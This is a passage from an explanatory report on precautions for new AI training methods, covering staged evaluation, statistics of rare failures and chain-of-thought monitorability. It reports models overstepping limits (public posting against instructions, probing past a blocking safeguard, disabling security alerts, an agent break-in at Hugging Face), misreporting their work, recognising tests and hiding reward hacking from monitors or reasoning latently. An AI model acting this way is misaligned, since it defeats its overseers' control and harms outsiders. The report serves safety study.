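However, the biologists could reason from detailed knowledge of how immune systems recognise bacteria, while AI researchers have no comparable theory that predicts a model's behaviour from its training method. Mirror bacteria would also need years of difficult work that others could notice, whereas a developer can try some new training methods by changing code and running it on computers it already has. Few people stood to lose money from an agreement about mirror life, and it would be harder to reach if a mirror bacterium were already a popular product.

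### The TGN1412 drug trial

The antibody TGN1412 passed the usual safety tests before it nearly killed the first people to receive it. TeGenero, a small German company, had developed it to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. The antibody activated T cells, which help to direct the immune system, without one of the signals they normally need. Attarwala (2010) reports in *TGN1412* that monkeys had tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks. The volunteers were to get 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a dose 500 times smaller.

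TeGenero knew that the drug might trigger a sudden release of cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use as signals. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) quotes a letter on the company's headed paper that called this risk low but not impossible. The medical assessor at Britain's drug regulator did not question the plan to give the drug to healthy people or the interval between volunteers.

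On 13 March 2006, staff at a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London treated eight men at ten-minute intervals, starting at 8:00. Six received the drug, the last of them at 9:00, and two received a placebo. Symptoms began within one to two hours, and by midnight all six men given the drug needed intensive care. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that all six survived, and *Living in LALA land?* reports that some had permanent injuries. If the staff had waited two hours after giving the first man the drug, they would probably have spared the other five.

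Investigators found nothing wrong with the drug batch, and the staff had followed the approved plan. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* attributes the failure of the monkey tests to a difference between species. The human T cells that caused the reaction carry CD28, the molecule TGN1412 attaches to, but the equivalent cells in those monkeys do not.

Tests on human blood were also misleading. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reports that investigators added TGN1412 to blood samples after the trial and saw no cytokine storm. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* reports that researchers then reproduced the reaction by fixing the antibody in place before exposing white blood cells to it. A laboratory could therefore have detected the hazard before the trial, but only with a test that nobody had yet thought to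 run.

The government set up an inquiry under Gordon Duff, a professor of medicine. Its interim report, which Science Business covered in *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*, recommended giving a new high-risk drug to one person first and allowing time for any reaction to develop. The final report kept this advice and also called for outside experts to help assess such trials, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*. Applied Clinical Trials reported that the inquiry recommended extra care when a risky drug was given to a distinctly different group of people, even if others had already taken it.

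The Royal Statistical Society added that researchers should justify the interval between volunteers and state how long laboratory results would take. In the TGN1412 trial, the cytokine results may not have been ready in time to help anyone. The society also criticised the early public reassurances, which relied mainly on the good safety record of chemical drugs. Britain's regulator had approved only 40 first-in-human trials of antibodies like TGN1412 since May 2004. AI developers make a similar mistake when they use experience with older training methods as evidence that a new one is safe.

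The one-person rule applies fairly directly to staged tests of AI models, but it works best when the harm is quick, common and visible. Within hours, TGN1412 harmed everyone who received it. If a model fails badly in one conversation out of 10,000, the first 100 conversations have only about a 1% chance of revealing the failure.

Some harms also take longer to appear than researchers would find convenient to wait. Attarwala describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that seemed safe for the liver in a pilot study of 43 patients treated for two or four weeks. In the thirteenth week of a later trial, a patient suddenly developed liver failure. The researchers took every patient off the drug, but seven more became severely ill, and five died. Researchers therefore need to match the waiting period to the hazard, which is difficult when they don't know what the hazard is.

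TeGenero filed for insolvency within four months because it could no longer attract investors. A small company with one drug has a strong financial reason to avoid such an accident. A large AI company with many products might survive a comparable failure, and other people could bear much of the harm.

### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had relied on a calculation that omitted something important. They expected a yield equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT, with a likely range of 4 to 8 million, but the actual yield was 15 million, two and a half times the central prediction.

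The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which takes part in fusion, and assumed that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. In the explosion, lithium-7 also produced tritium and released more neutrons. The range of 4 to 8 million tons covered errors only in the processes the designers had included, so it did not account for this reaction.

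The officials in charge of safety had planned for the smaller explosion. They also went ahead after the wind forecast had worsened. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited atolls to the east, and evacuating more than 200 islanders took two to three days. The ash also reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and one died that September.

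The United States then greatly enlarged the danger zone. But its predictions for other bombs in the series were also poor. The next test, Romeo, yielded 11 million tons, against an original prediction of 4 million. A later one, Koon, produced about a tenth of the yield its designers expected. Large errors in both directions suggest that lithium-7 was not the only thing the designers didn't fully understand.

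Calculation alone is sometimes enough to assess a hazard. In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Even with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, they found that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. The Bravo safety plan, by contrast, was based on the result the designers thought most likely.

An AI developer that uses small training runs to forecast a large one should therefore make the large run's containment strong enough for a result well beyond the forecast. If the developer chooses safeguards based on the forecast, any error in the forecast will also make the safeguards wrong. Widening the range of predicted capabilities won't help much if the model has an ability that the forecast left out.

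AI developers can stop a training run, which can last for months, and examine a checkpoint, whereas a nuclear explosion is over almost at once. But they may finish training a model without learning that anything went wrong. In the Bravo test, instruments measured the yield soon after the explosion, and physicists could then correct their calculations.

### Where AI training differs most

| Case | Who could do it | Commercial stakes | Physical containment | Ease of copying | Measuring the hazard |
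|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Molecular biology laboratories, mostly with public money | Small at first | Good, especially with weakened bacteria | Required trained staff | Possible within a few years |
| Altered viruses | Specialised laboratories | Small | Good, but accidents happen | Methods spread, but the work needs skill | Accident rates poorly known |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Small | Inadequate, according to the 2024 warning | Much easier after the first success | Only indirectly, without building it |
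| TGN1412 | One company and its contractor | Decisive for the company | The drug could not spread between people | Needed a drug manufacturer | Clear within hours of the first dose |
| Castle Bravo | Two governments | None | None after the explosion | Very difficult | Clear soon after the explosion |
| AI training | A few companies at the largest scale, many groups for fine-tuning | Very large | Possible on isolated computers | Easy for anyone with the weights | Partial, and tests can miss it |

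A voluntary moratorium worked in 1974 because a fairly small community of scientists knew one another, depended on the same funders and had little to sell. The largest AI developers are also few, but they compete for customers and investors, and a company that pauses may lose both. Thousands of others can fine-tune an open model without joining any agreement.

A developer can adopt several of the other precautions even if its rivals do not, though they take time. It can restrict a model's first use, allow time for problems to appear and build safeguards for a worse result than it expects. It can also study the hazard directly, as NIH tried to do with recombinant DNA.

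## Testing a new method in stages

In staged evaluation, a developer increases a model's scale or people's access to it only after reviewing the results so far. The staff in the TGN1412 trial would have followed this approach if they had treated one man and waited to see how he reacted before treating the next. A sensible order for a new training method is to test it on small models, medium-sized models and checkpoints of the large training run, then move to restricted internal deployment, limited release and general release.

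Many companies have already promised parts of this sequence. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares their policies and finds that they commonly cover testing during training, before deployment and after it, as well as conditions for halting development. A stopping condition works best if the developer writes it down before seeing any results. By the end of a large run, the developer has spent the money and may have planned a launch, so it has a strong incentive to explain away a bad result.

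### Stages before the model is finished

Models with a few billion weights are cheap enough to train many times. A team can train some with the new method and some with the old, on the same data, and compare them. This is the best chance to find out whether the method itself changes behaviour, because few developers can afford to train their largest model again with the old method as a control. The team will learn little from this comparison about abilities that small models lack. The team should stop if the new method produces significantly worse behaviour than the old one and nobody can correct the behaviour.

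Medium-sized models, with perhaps tens of billions of weights, show how behaviour changes with size, but may still be too small to show every hazard. Before training them, the team should forecast their behaviour from the small models. It should stop if harmful behaviour grows with size. It should also stop if the forecast is badly wrong in either direction, because the argument for the large run depends on a similar forecast. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale.

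Checkpoints give the first direct evidence about the large model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misalignment across the steps of reinforcement learning and using them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines also recommend that, after a safety analysis, the company use checkpoints to attack its own containment.

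Testing a checkpoint can't show how the rest of training will change the model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported in April 2025 that a former technical employee had criticised OpenAI for running safety tests on checkpoints instead of final models. OpenAI replied that the two were nearly identical. That may have been true of those models, but a developer needs to check it each time. In the insecure-code experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 passed at step 8 of 40 but was significantly misaligned by the end.

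A run should stop if misalignment rises sharply between checkpoints, or if the model gains a dangerous ability before safeguards are ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar rule. If a model reaches the framework's High level in a dangerous capability, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

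### Stages after people start using it

In restricted internal deployment, selected staff use the model for real work under monitoring. This can reveal failures that depend on long tasks, disorganised files or ambiguous instructions. However, OpenAI notes that its staff's work may not resemble other people's, that monitors can miss misbehaviour, and that a safeguard that blocks an action also hides what the model would have done next. Employees are also unlikely to try every kind of criminal misuse. Access should stop after any serious action outside the model's permissions. It should also stop after a serious failure that earlier tests missed, since the developer relied on those tests when it granted access.

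A limited release exposes the model to unfamiliar tasks and to users who don't work for the developer. It can't reveal very rare failures, and if it is short, it can't reveal failures that develop slowly. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and was to reach all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A few days may be enough to notice obvious, frequent failures, but emotional reliance on a chatbot could take months to develop. The developer should stop expanding the release if a new kind of serious harm appears or if a known failure occurs much more often than it forecast.

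General release finally exposes the model to the full range of users, including coordinated attackers such as those who corrupted Tay. It can reveal failures too rare to appear in any earlier stage, but only after they have affected someone. The developer may still have trouble tracing slow social effects to one model among many. If serious harm appears, the developer should restrict the model or restore the previous version. It can do this only if it still controls the weights.

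### When small-scale results mislead

A forecast from small models is most reliable when the behaviour changes smoothly across several model sizes and the large run is only slightly larger than the biggest of them. The data, reward and environment also need to stay the same. Even then, the forecast covers only what the team measured.

Some abilities appear late. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step it completes the task in 11% of attempts, and at 95% in 60%. Steady improvement at each step therefore looks like a sudden new ability, and the same is true of a harmful plan with ten steps. Measuring the separate steps in smaller models can give some warning.

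Trends can also reverse. Zhang and colleagues told a small model in its system prompt to leak sensitive data, then trained it on ordinary coding problems. The share of risky answers fell quickly, although the reward did not measure risk. The model had scored badly because it was writing harmful code instead of solving the problem. The researchers warn that a more capable model might do both and still score well. When they added a reward for following all instructions, the share of risky answers rose during training.

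Longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. If it takes an unauthorised action once in 10,000 steps on average, a 20-step task has a 0.2% chance of containing at least one, but a 5,000-step task has a 39% chance. These figures assume a constant rate, which may be optimistic, since OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions.

### Models that recognise a test

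A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI calls this recognition evaluation awareness. More capable models are better at noticing invented data or an obstacle that looks planted, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. In that case, smaller models' good results are partly due to their not noticing the test.

In one study, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The obvious worry is the reverse, that models will behave better when they think someone is watching. The models' beliefs about what the test was measuring helped to explain the gap. For example, a model might ignore a warning if it believes that the evaluator wants to see it overcome obstacles.

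Models that scored better in those tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. They are less useful for a stopping rule such as "no more than one violation in 1,000 tasks", which depends on the rate itself.

OpenAI tries to make its tests more realistic by taking real conversations, removing identifying details and having a new model continue them. For tasks that involve tools, another model simulates the tools' responses, and mistakes in the simulation can still reveal that it is a test. Its September guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting a limit above which further progress is blocked. This rule would be useful, but it could miss a model that recognises a test without showing it.

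The problem is growing in released models. According to OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of every other use. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

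p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. If the true rate were above this limit, fewer than one test in 20 would come out clean, so statisticians call the limit a 95% upper bound.

After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1%. A service with ten million uses could have 10,000 failures without contradicting the test. The real number might be much lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that. The table shows how slowly the bound improves.

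| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

To limit the expected number of failures to one, a developer would need 30 million clean trials, three times the number of uses it wants to protect.

Real tests often give weaker bounds than these figures. If a developer runs 30 prompts 100 times each and each prompt nearly always produces the same behaviour, the test has closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, and the bound is about 10%. If the program that checks the answers detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble later use.

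Another problem is that trials of a new training method usually involve only one trained model. Running the same method again with a different random seed might produce a model that behaves differently, so what a team can learn about the method depends on the number of training runs, however many trials each model goes through. If three runs all produce well-behaved models, the method could still go wrong in up to 63% of runs, at 95% confidence. This figure comes from the exact formula, because the approximation 3/n, where n is the number of runs, is accurate only for larger n. Small models help because a team can afford to train 30 of them.

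### Forecasting rare failures

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a model was to produce a bad answer to each question, instead of recording whether it did so once. This lets testers learn more from a test in which nothing goes wrong. A question that produces a bad answer once in 1,000 attempts usually looks safe in an ordinary test, but knowing that probability warns testers that a slightly different question might produce bad answers more often.

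Let Q(n) be the probability of a bad answer that only one question in n exceeds. The researchers used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, to justify the formula

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

The constants C and k come from fitting the formula to the ten riskiest questions in the test. Under this formula, −log Q shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold.

In an invented example, Q is 1 in 10,000 for n = 100 and 1 in 1,000 for n = 1,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q falls from 4 to 3, or to three-quarters of its earlier value. It should fall by the same ratio with each further tenfold increase in n, to 2.25 for 10,000 questions and about 1.69 for 100,000, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%. Developers can therefore use a test of 1,000 questions to anticipate a question that will elicit a bad answer about once in 50 attempts, even though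 the test contained no such question.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across their misuse forecasts of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the questions. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

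The researchers also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. In cases where no test prompt had made the model favour the bad answer, their forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, a modest improvement on the simpler method's 0.18. They note that multiple-choice answers may not match a model's behaviour in open-ended work.

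The forecasts assume that the test questions come from the same source as later ones, but attackers adapt and users find new purposes for a model. The ten riskiest test questions must also be a reliable guide to the most extreme ones, and a different sample could give a different ten. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, while a popular service receives billions of questions. Most importantly for a new training method, somebody has to name the bad behaviour before anyone can estimate its probability.

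OpenAI looks for behaviour that nobody has named by giving AI agents a large amount of computing power to alter tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will occur. A developer can then add the failure to its tests and estimate its frequency with a method like that of Jones and colleagues.

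### Harm during training

These calculations concern a model's answers after training or at a checkpoint, but a model whose code runs during training can do harm earlier. Zhang and colleagues studied this with 108 invented scenarios and eight models of 4 to 14 billion weights. They trained the five ordinary models three times on each scenario, but the three reasoning models only once, because even one round of training for those took about 750 hours of chip time.

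The reasoning models looked fairly safe when the system prompt contained only background information, such as a developer's worry about a rival model. Qwen3-4B-thinking scored 3.3%, which came from harmful code in one of 36 scenarios. The researchers then put the same kind of information in a file that the models could find while working. Qwen3-4B-thinking's score rose to 84.2%, and Qwen3-8B-thinking's rose from 5.8% to 69.2%. A team that had tested only the system prompts would have approved a training environment in which these models often wrote harmful code.

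The sample is too small for precise rates. Even if a model had behaved well in all 36 scenarios, the upper bound on its rate of bad behavior would have been 8%. The researchers conjecture that larger models would not be significantly safer, but their data show no clear trend when the models had only background information. The ordinary versions of Qwen3 scored 29.2% at 4 billion weights, 21.7% at 8 billion and 25.6% at 14 billion.

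The study is still a good reason to monitor training from the first small runs. Training the models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help, so good results on ordinary safety tests would not justify removing the monitoring.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI trained a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods. The model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and the company gave some staff limited, monitored access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

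In one case, OpenAI told the model to report its results only inside the company, but the model also posted them on a public website. In another, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted for the same problem, and kept trying after a safeguard blocked its first attempt. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, partly because the company had written them for models that work for shorter periods. Its safeguards also tended to check one action at a time, so they could miss a series of actions that each looked acceptable but together amounted to something nobody would have approved.

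OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions.
- It added a monitor that examines the whole course of a session and can pause it for the user to check.
- It made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

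Repeating the failed tasks was a sensible minimum, but it mainly tested the safeguards on failures OpenAI already knew about. The company did not publish the number of tasks or the share of misbehaviour caught. Its judgement of severity is also questionable. In one of the missed cases, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' computing environments, but failed. In another, it issued a command that could have stopped every process it was allowed to stop, but the command timed out. Little harm followed in either case, but a severity rating based only on the outcome would ignore the role of luck.

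In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details, but warned against using deployment to patch failures one by one without correcting the underlying problem. Better memory for instructions may address one cause, but it would not help if a model remembers a restriction and ignores it to finish the task, as this model sometimes did.

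### GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months later, OpenAI had a similar problem with a model it intended to release. In late September, it cancelled the October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at persisting with difficult tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes went ahead without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done.

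Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so it would keep some of the work behind the version it rejected.

The decision shows that a company can stop a release because of how a model behaves, not only because of what it can do. It also meant that customers waited a few weeks longer for a better model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two to seven weeks after the earlier model would have appeared. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the replacement beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of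 professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

It is harder to tell whether the replacement solved the problem. In the safety report that thezvi quotes, OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one reason OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, but unless OpenAI publishes a numerical limit and both models' scores, outsiders can't rule out that the company lowered its standard.

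Results also depend on who designs the test. To evaluate GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model never exceeded its authority in that test, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did in 48% of cases. But the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A developer that builds tests from past incidents should therefore also use tests that its training team has never seen.

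### OpenAI's three-stage review

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Reviewers assess whether the model and its safeguards together are sufficient for what the model can do and access.

The most important safeguards change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI is least certain that a model is aligned, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that in internal deployment, staff can give a model wider access to the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment, along with monitoring and other controls.

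This order is sound, because a developer should not depend on alignment before testing for it. It also makes the research-stage evidence very important. If a model recognises tests, or if the tests involve only short tasks, the company may relax containment based on results that will not carry over to real work. OpenAI has started to prepare safety cases, which should make such assumptions easier to examine.

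Outsiders will check some of the evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November giving METR and three other organisations access to material such as checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people in the company for four months to study questions including whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. thezvi objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

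### Is limited deployment necessary?

OpenAI concluded from the long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers also need limited deployment, close monitoring and the ability to pause. In another incident OpenAI reports, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the company's chat system, and the agent disabled security alerts because it misread the instruction as covering them too. A test designer would have had difficulty anticipating this.

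Critics reply that internal deployment already exposes people outside the company to the model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the long-running model and an unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face break-in both affected people outside OpenAI, even though the public had no access to either. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares this to a new aircraft that crashes during a test flight and hits people not on board. Models used inside a company also help build their successors, so a faulty one could spoil research results without anyone noticing.

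The public posting shows how hard it can be to reverse such exposure. The results concerned a competition to train a small model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly withdrew them, but other participants had already seen them, and six successive record-setting entries cited them. The information was harmless, but confidential data would have been just as hard to take back.

That posting also weakens OpenAI's argument, because it happened during an internal evaluation, not while an employee was using the model for ordinary work. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test too. OpenAI could have learned about this kind of persistence from longer tests on computers with no outside connection. These two failures are better evidence for longer tests and stronger containment than for early deployment.

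Limited deployment is still needed to find failures that depend on real work, such as the misunderstood instruction. But a developer should prepare for it as it would for a release, because the danger to outsiders depends on what the model can reach, not on who is using it. Under OpenAI's new system, outside exposure rises sharply when a model leaves research and regains internet access. A developer could make that step smaller by first letting staff use the model on a copy of their working systems with no outside connections, then adding those connections one at a time. The model would be less useful at first and might recognise the copy as a test, but an early mistake would be much less likely to affect anyone outside the company.

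## The norm against training methods that hide a model's reasoning

Much of the monitoring in staged testing involves reading a model's chain of thought, which helps only while models reason in words people can follow. In 2025, researchers from competing companies urged developers to preserve this readability, although nobody had shown that losing it had caused harm. An informal norm has since developed against training that scores the content of a model's reasoning or moves the reasoning out of text altogether.

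### Why readable reasoning helps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A model with 60 layers gets 60 sequential rounds of computation before it produces the next token. If a problem needs more rounds than that, the model must write down intermediate results and read them back. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) gives this as one reason monitoring works. His other reason is that models have had trouble keeping information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

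The monitor is usually another language model, which reads the reasoning and flags signs of bad intent. Highly destructive actions are often obvious without the reasoning. But if a model does poor work on a safety project, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, cites this as a case where the chain of thought could help. Reasoning is also useful after an accident. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who noted that investigators had few other ways to work out what happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

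OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict things people want to know about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. OpenAI's score multiplies the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

Written reasoning can also be unfaithful, meaning it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, but the model's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

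A monitor can still be useful when a model's reasoning is only partly faithful, as long as the reasoning contains evidence of the misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A short, clear explanation that leaves out the deciding step is legible but has poor coverage.

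### Rewarding or punishing the reasoning

If a monitor catches a model planning to cheat, an obvious response is to lower the model's reward whenever that happens. In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI. They gave a reasoning model unfinished software and trained it to make all the tests pass. OpenAI reports that the model discovered two forms of reward hacking that worked in nearly every task. It often wrote out its plans in its chain of thought. A weaker model, GPT-4o, caught 95% of the hacks when it could read the reasoning, compared with 60% when it could see only the actions.

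The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. With a little of this training, the model cheated less and solved more problems properly. With more training, it still cheated at a substantial rate, but its reasoning no longer showed that it intended to cheat, so the monitor missed much of the cheating.

This is another example of Goodhart's law. The penalty applied when the monitor detected a plan to cheat, so the model could avoid it either by not cheating or by not writing the plan down. Either way, a developer who looked only at the monitor's readings would see the same improvement. Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if that means giving up some performance, which they called a monitorability tax.

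The experiment involved coding tasks and sustained, deliberate pressure, so it does not show how much pressure it takes to make a model's reasoning misleading. This threshold became important when companies discovered that they had accidentally applied a little pressure.

### Reasoning without words

Latent reasoning avoids the monitor in a different way, because the intermediate steps never become text. The best-known early example is Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought). *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with a small change to how a transformer continues its own output.

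An ordinary model generates text like this:

1. The layers turn the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the final hidden state.
2. The model converts the hidden state into a probability for each possible token and selects one.
3. It turns that token back into a list of numbers and uses this as the next input.

While reasoning, a Coconut model feeds its hidden state directly back in as the next input instead of converting it to a token. It can repeat this several times before it returns to writing words.

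A model discards a lot of information when it selects a token. One choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, while a hidden state may contain thousands of numbers. Hao and colleagues found that a hidden state could represent several possible next steps at once, so the model could explore alternatives in parallel instead of committing to one. Coconut outperformed written reasoning on some logic problems that required a lot of searching, and it offered a better trade-off between accuracy and the amount of computation used.

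Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, repeat some of their layers before producing each token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping and colleagues divided a model into opening layers P, a repeated block R and closing layers C. For an input x and r loops, the model computes

e = P(x)

s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)) for i = 1, 2, …, r

next-token probabilities = C(s_r)

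The starting state s₀ is random noise. Each loop refines the state and receives the input again through e. If P and C have 10 layers each and R has 20, one loop gives 40 rounds of computation per token, four loops give 100, and 50 loops give 1,020, all with the same number of weights. A developer can therefore increase the hidden computation after training without building a larger model.

*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) summarises the results. Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion weights on 800 billion tokens. It needed no special training examples, and its reasoning scores improved with up to 50 loops, when it used as much computation as a model with 50 billion weights. But loops run one after another, so each adds delay, and in standard designs each also takes up memory.

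| | Written reasoning | Coconut | Recurrent depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model feeds back | A chosen token | Its final hidden state | The state of a block of layers |
| Space used in the model's context | Grows with each token | Grows with each hidden step | No extra space |
| What an observer can read | All the written steps | Only text before and after the hidden steps | All written steps, but not the loops between tokens |

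As the table shows, a looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it may do so much of its reasoning between tokens that it no longer needs to write down the important parts.

In 2026 these methods are at very different stages. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, a February 2026 study of Coconut and a related method, used models of at most about 4 billion weights. Kahn reports that OpenAI used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model, following an earlier report in The Information, a technology publication. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the depth of Astra's computation is within about a factor of two of GPT-4's. At that depth, Astra would run far fewer than 50 loops through a large block.

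### What the 2025 position paper asks

The norm's main statement is a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Its argument has four premises.

1. On hard enough tasks, current models have to reason in text. The limit on computation per token supports this, but models may become able to do harder tasks without writing anything.
2. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't have to. This covers more behaviour, but it is only a habit, and training can change it.
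3. Monitoring the text catches some misbehaviour that other methods miss, though not all of it. The experiments by Baker and colleagues support this for reward hacking in code.
4. Developers could lose this advantage through their own choices. The possible causes include training that scores the reasoning, training that changes it indirectly, a drift away from readable English as reinforcement learning grows, and latent reasoning.

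Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability fell sharply. They do not call for a ban on latent reasoning or ask developers to prove a new architecture harmless, so the paper is closer to the weak form of the precautionary principle than the strong one.

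The paper had 41 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, the UK's AI Security Institute and several non-profits. Pachocki was one of them. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed it. This breadth makes the norm more credible, but people signed as researchers and did not commit their employers to anything.

### OpenAI's rule and the accidental breaches

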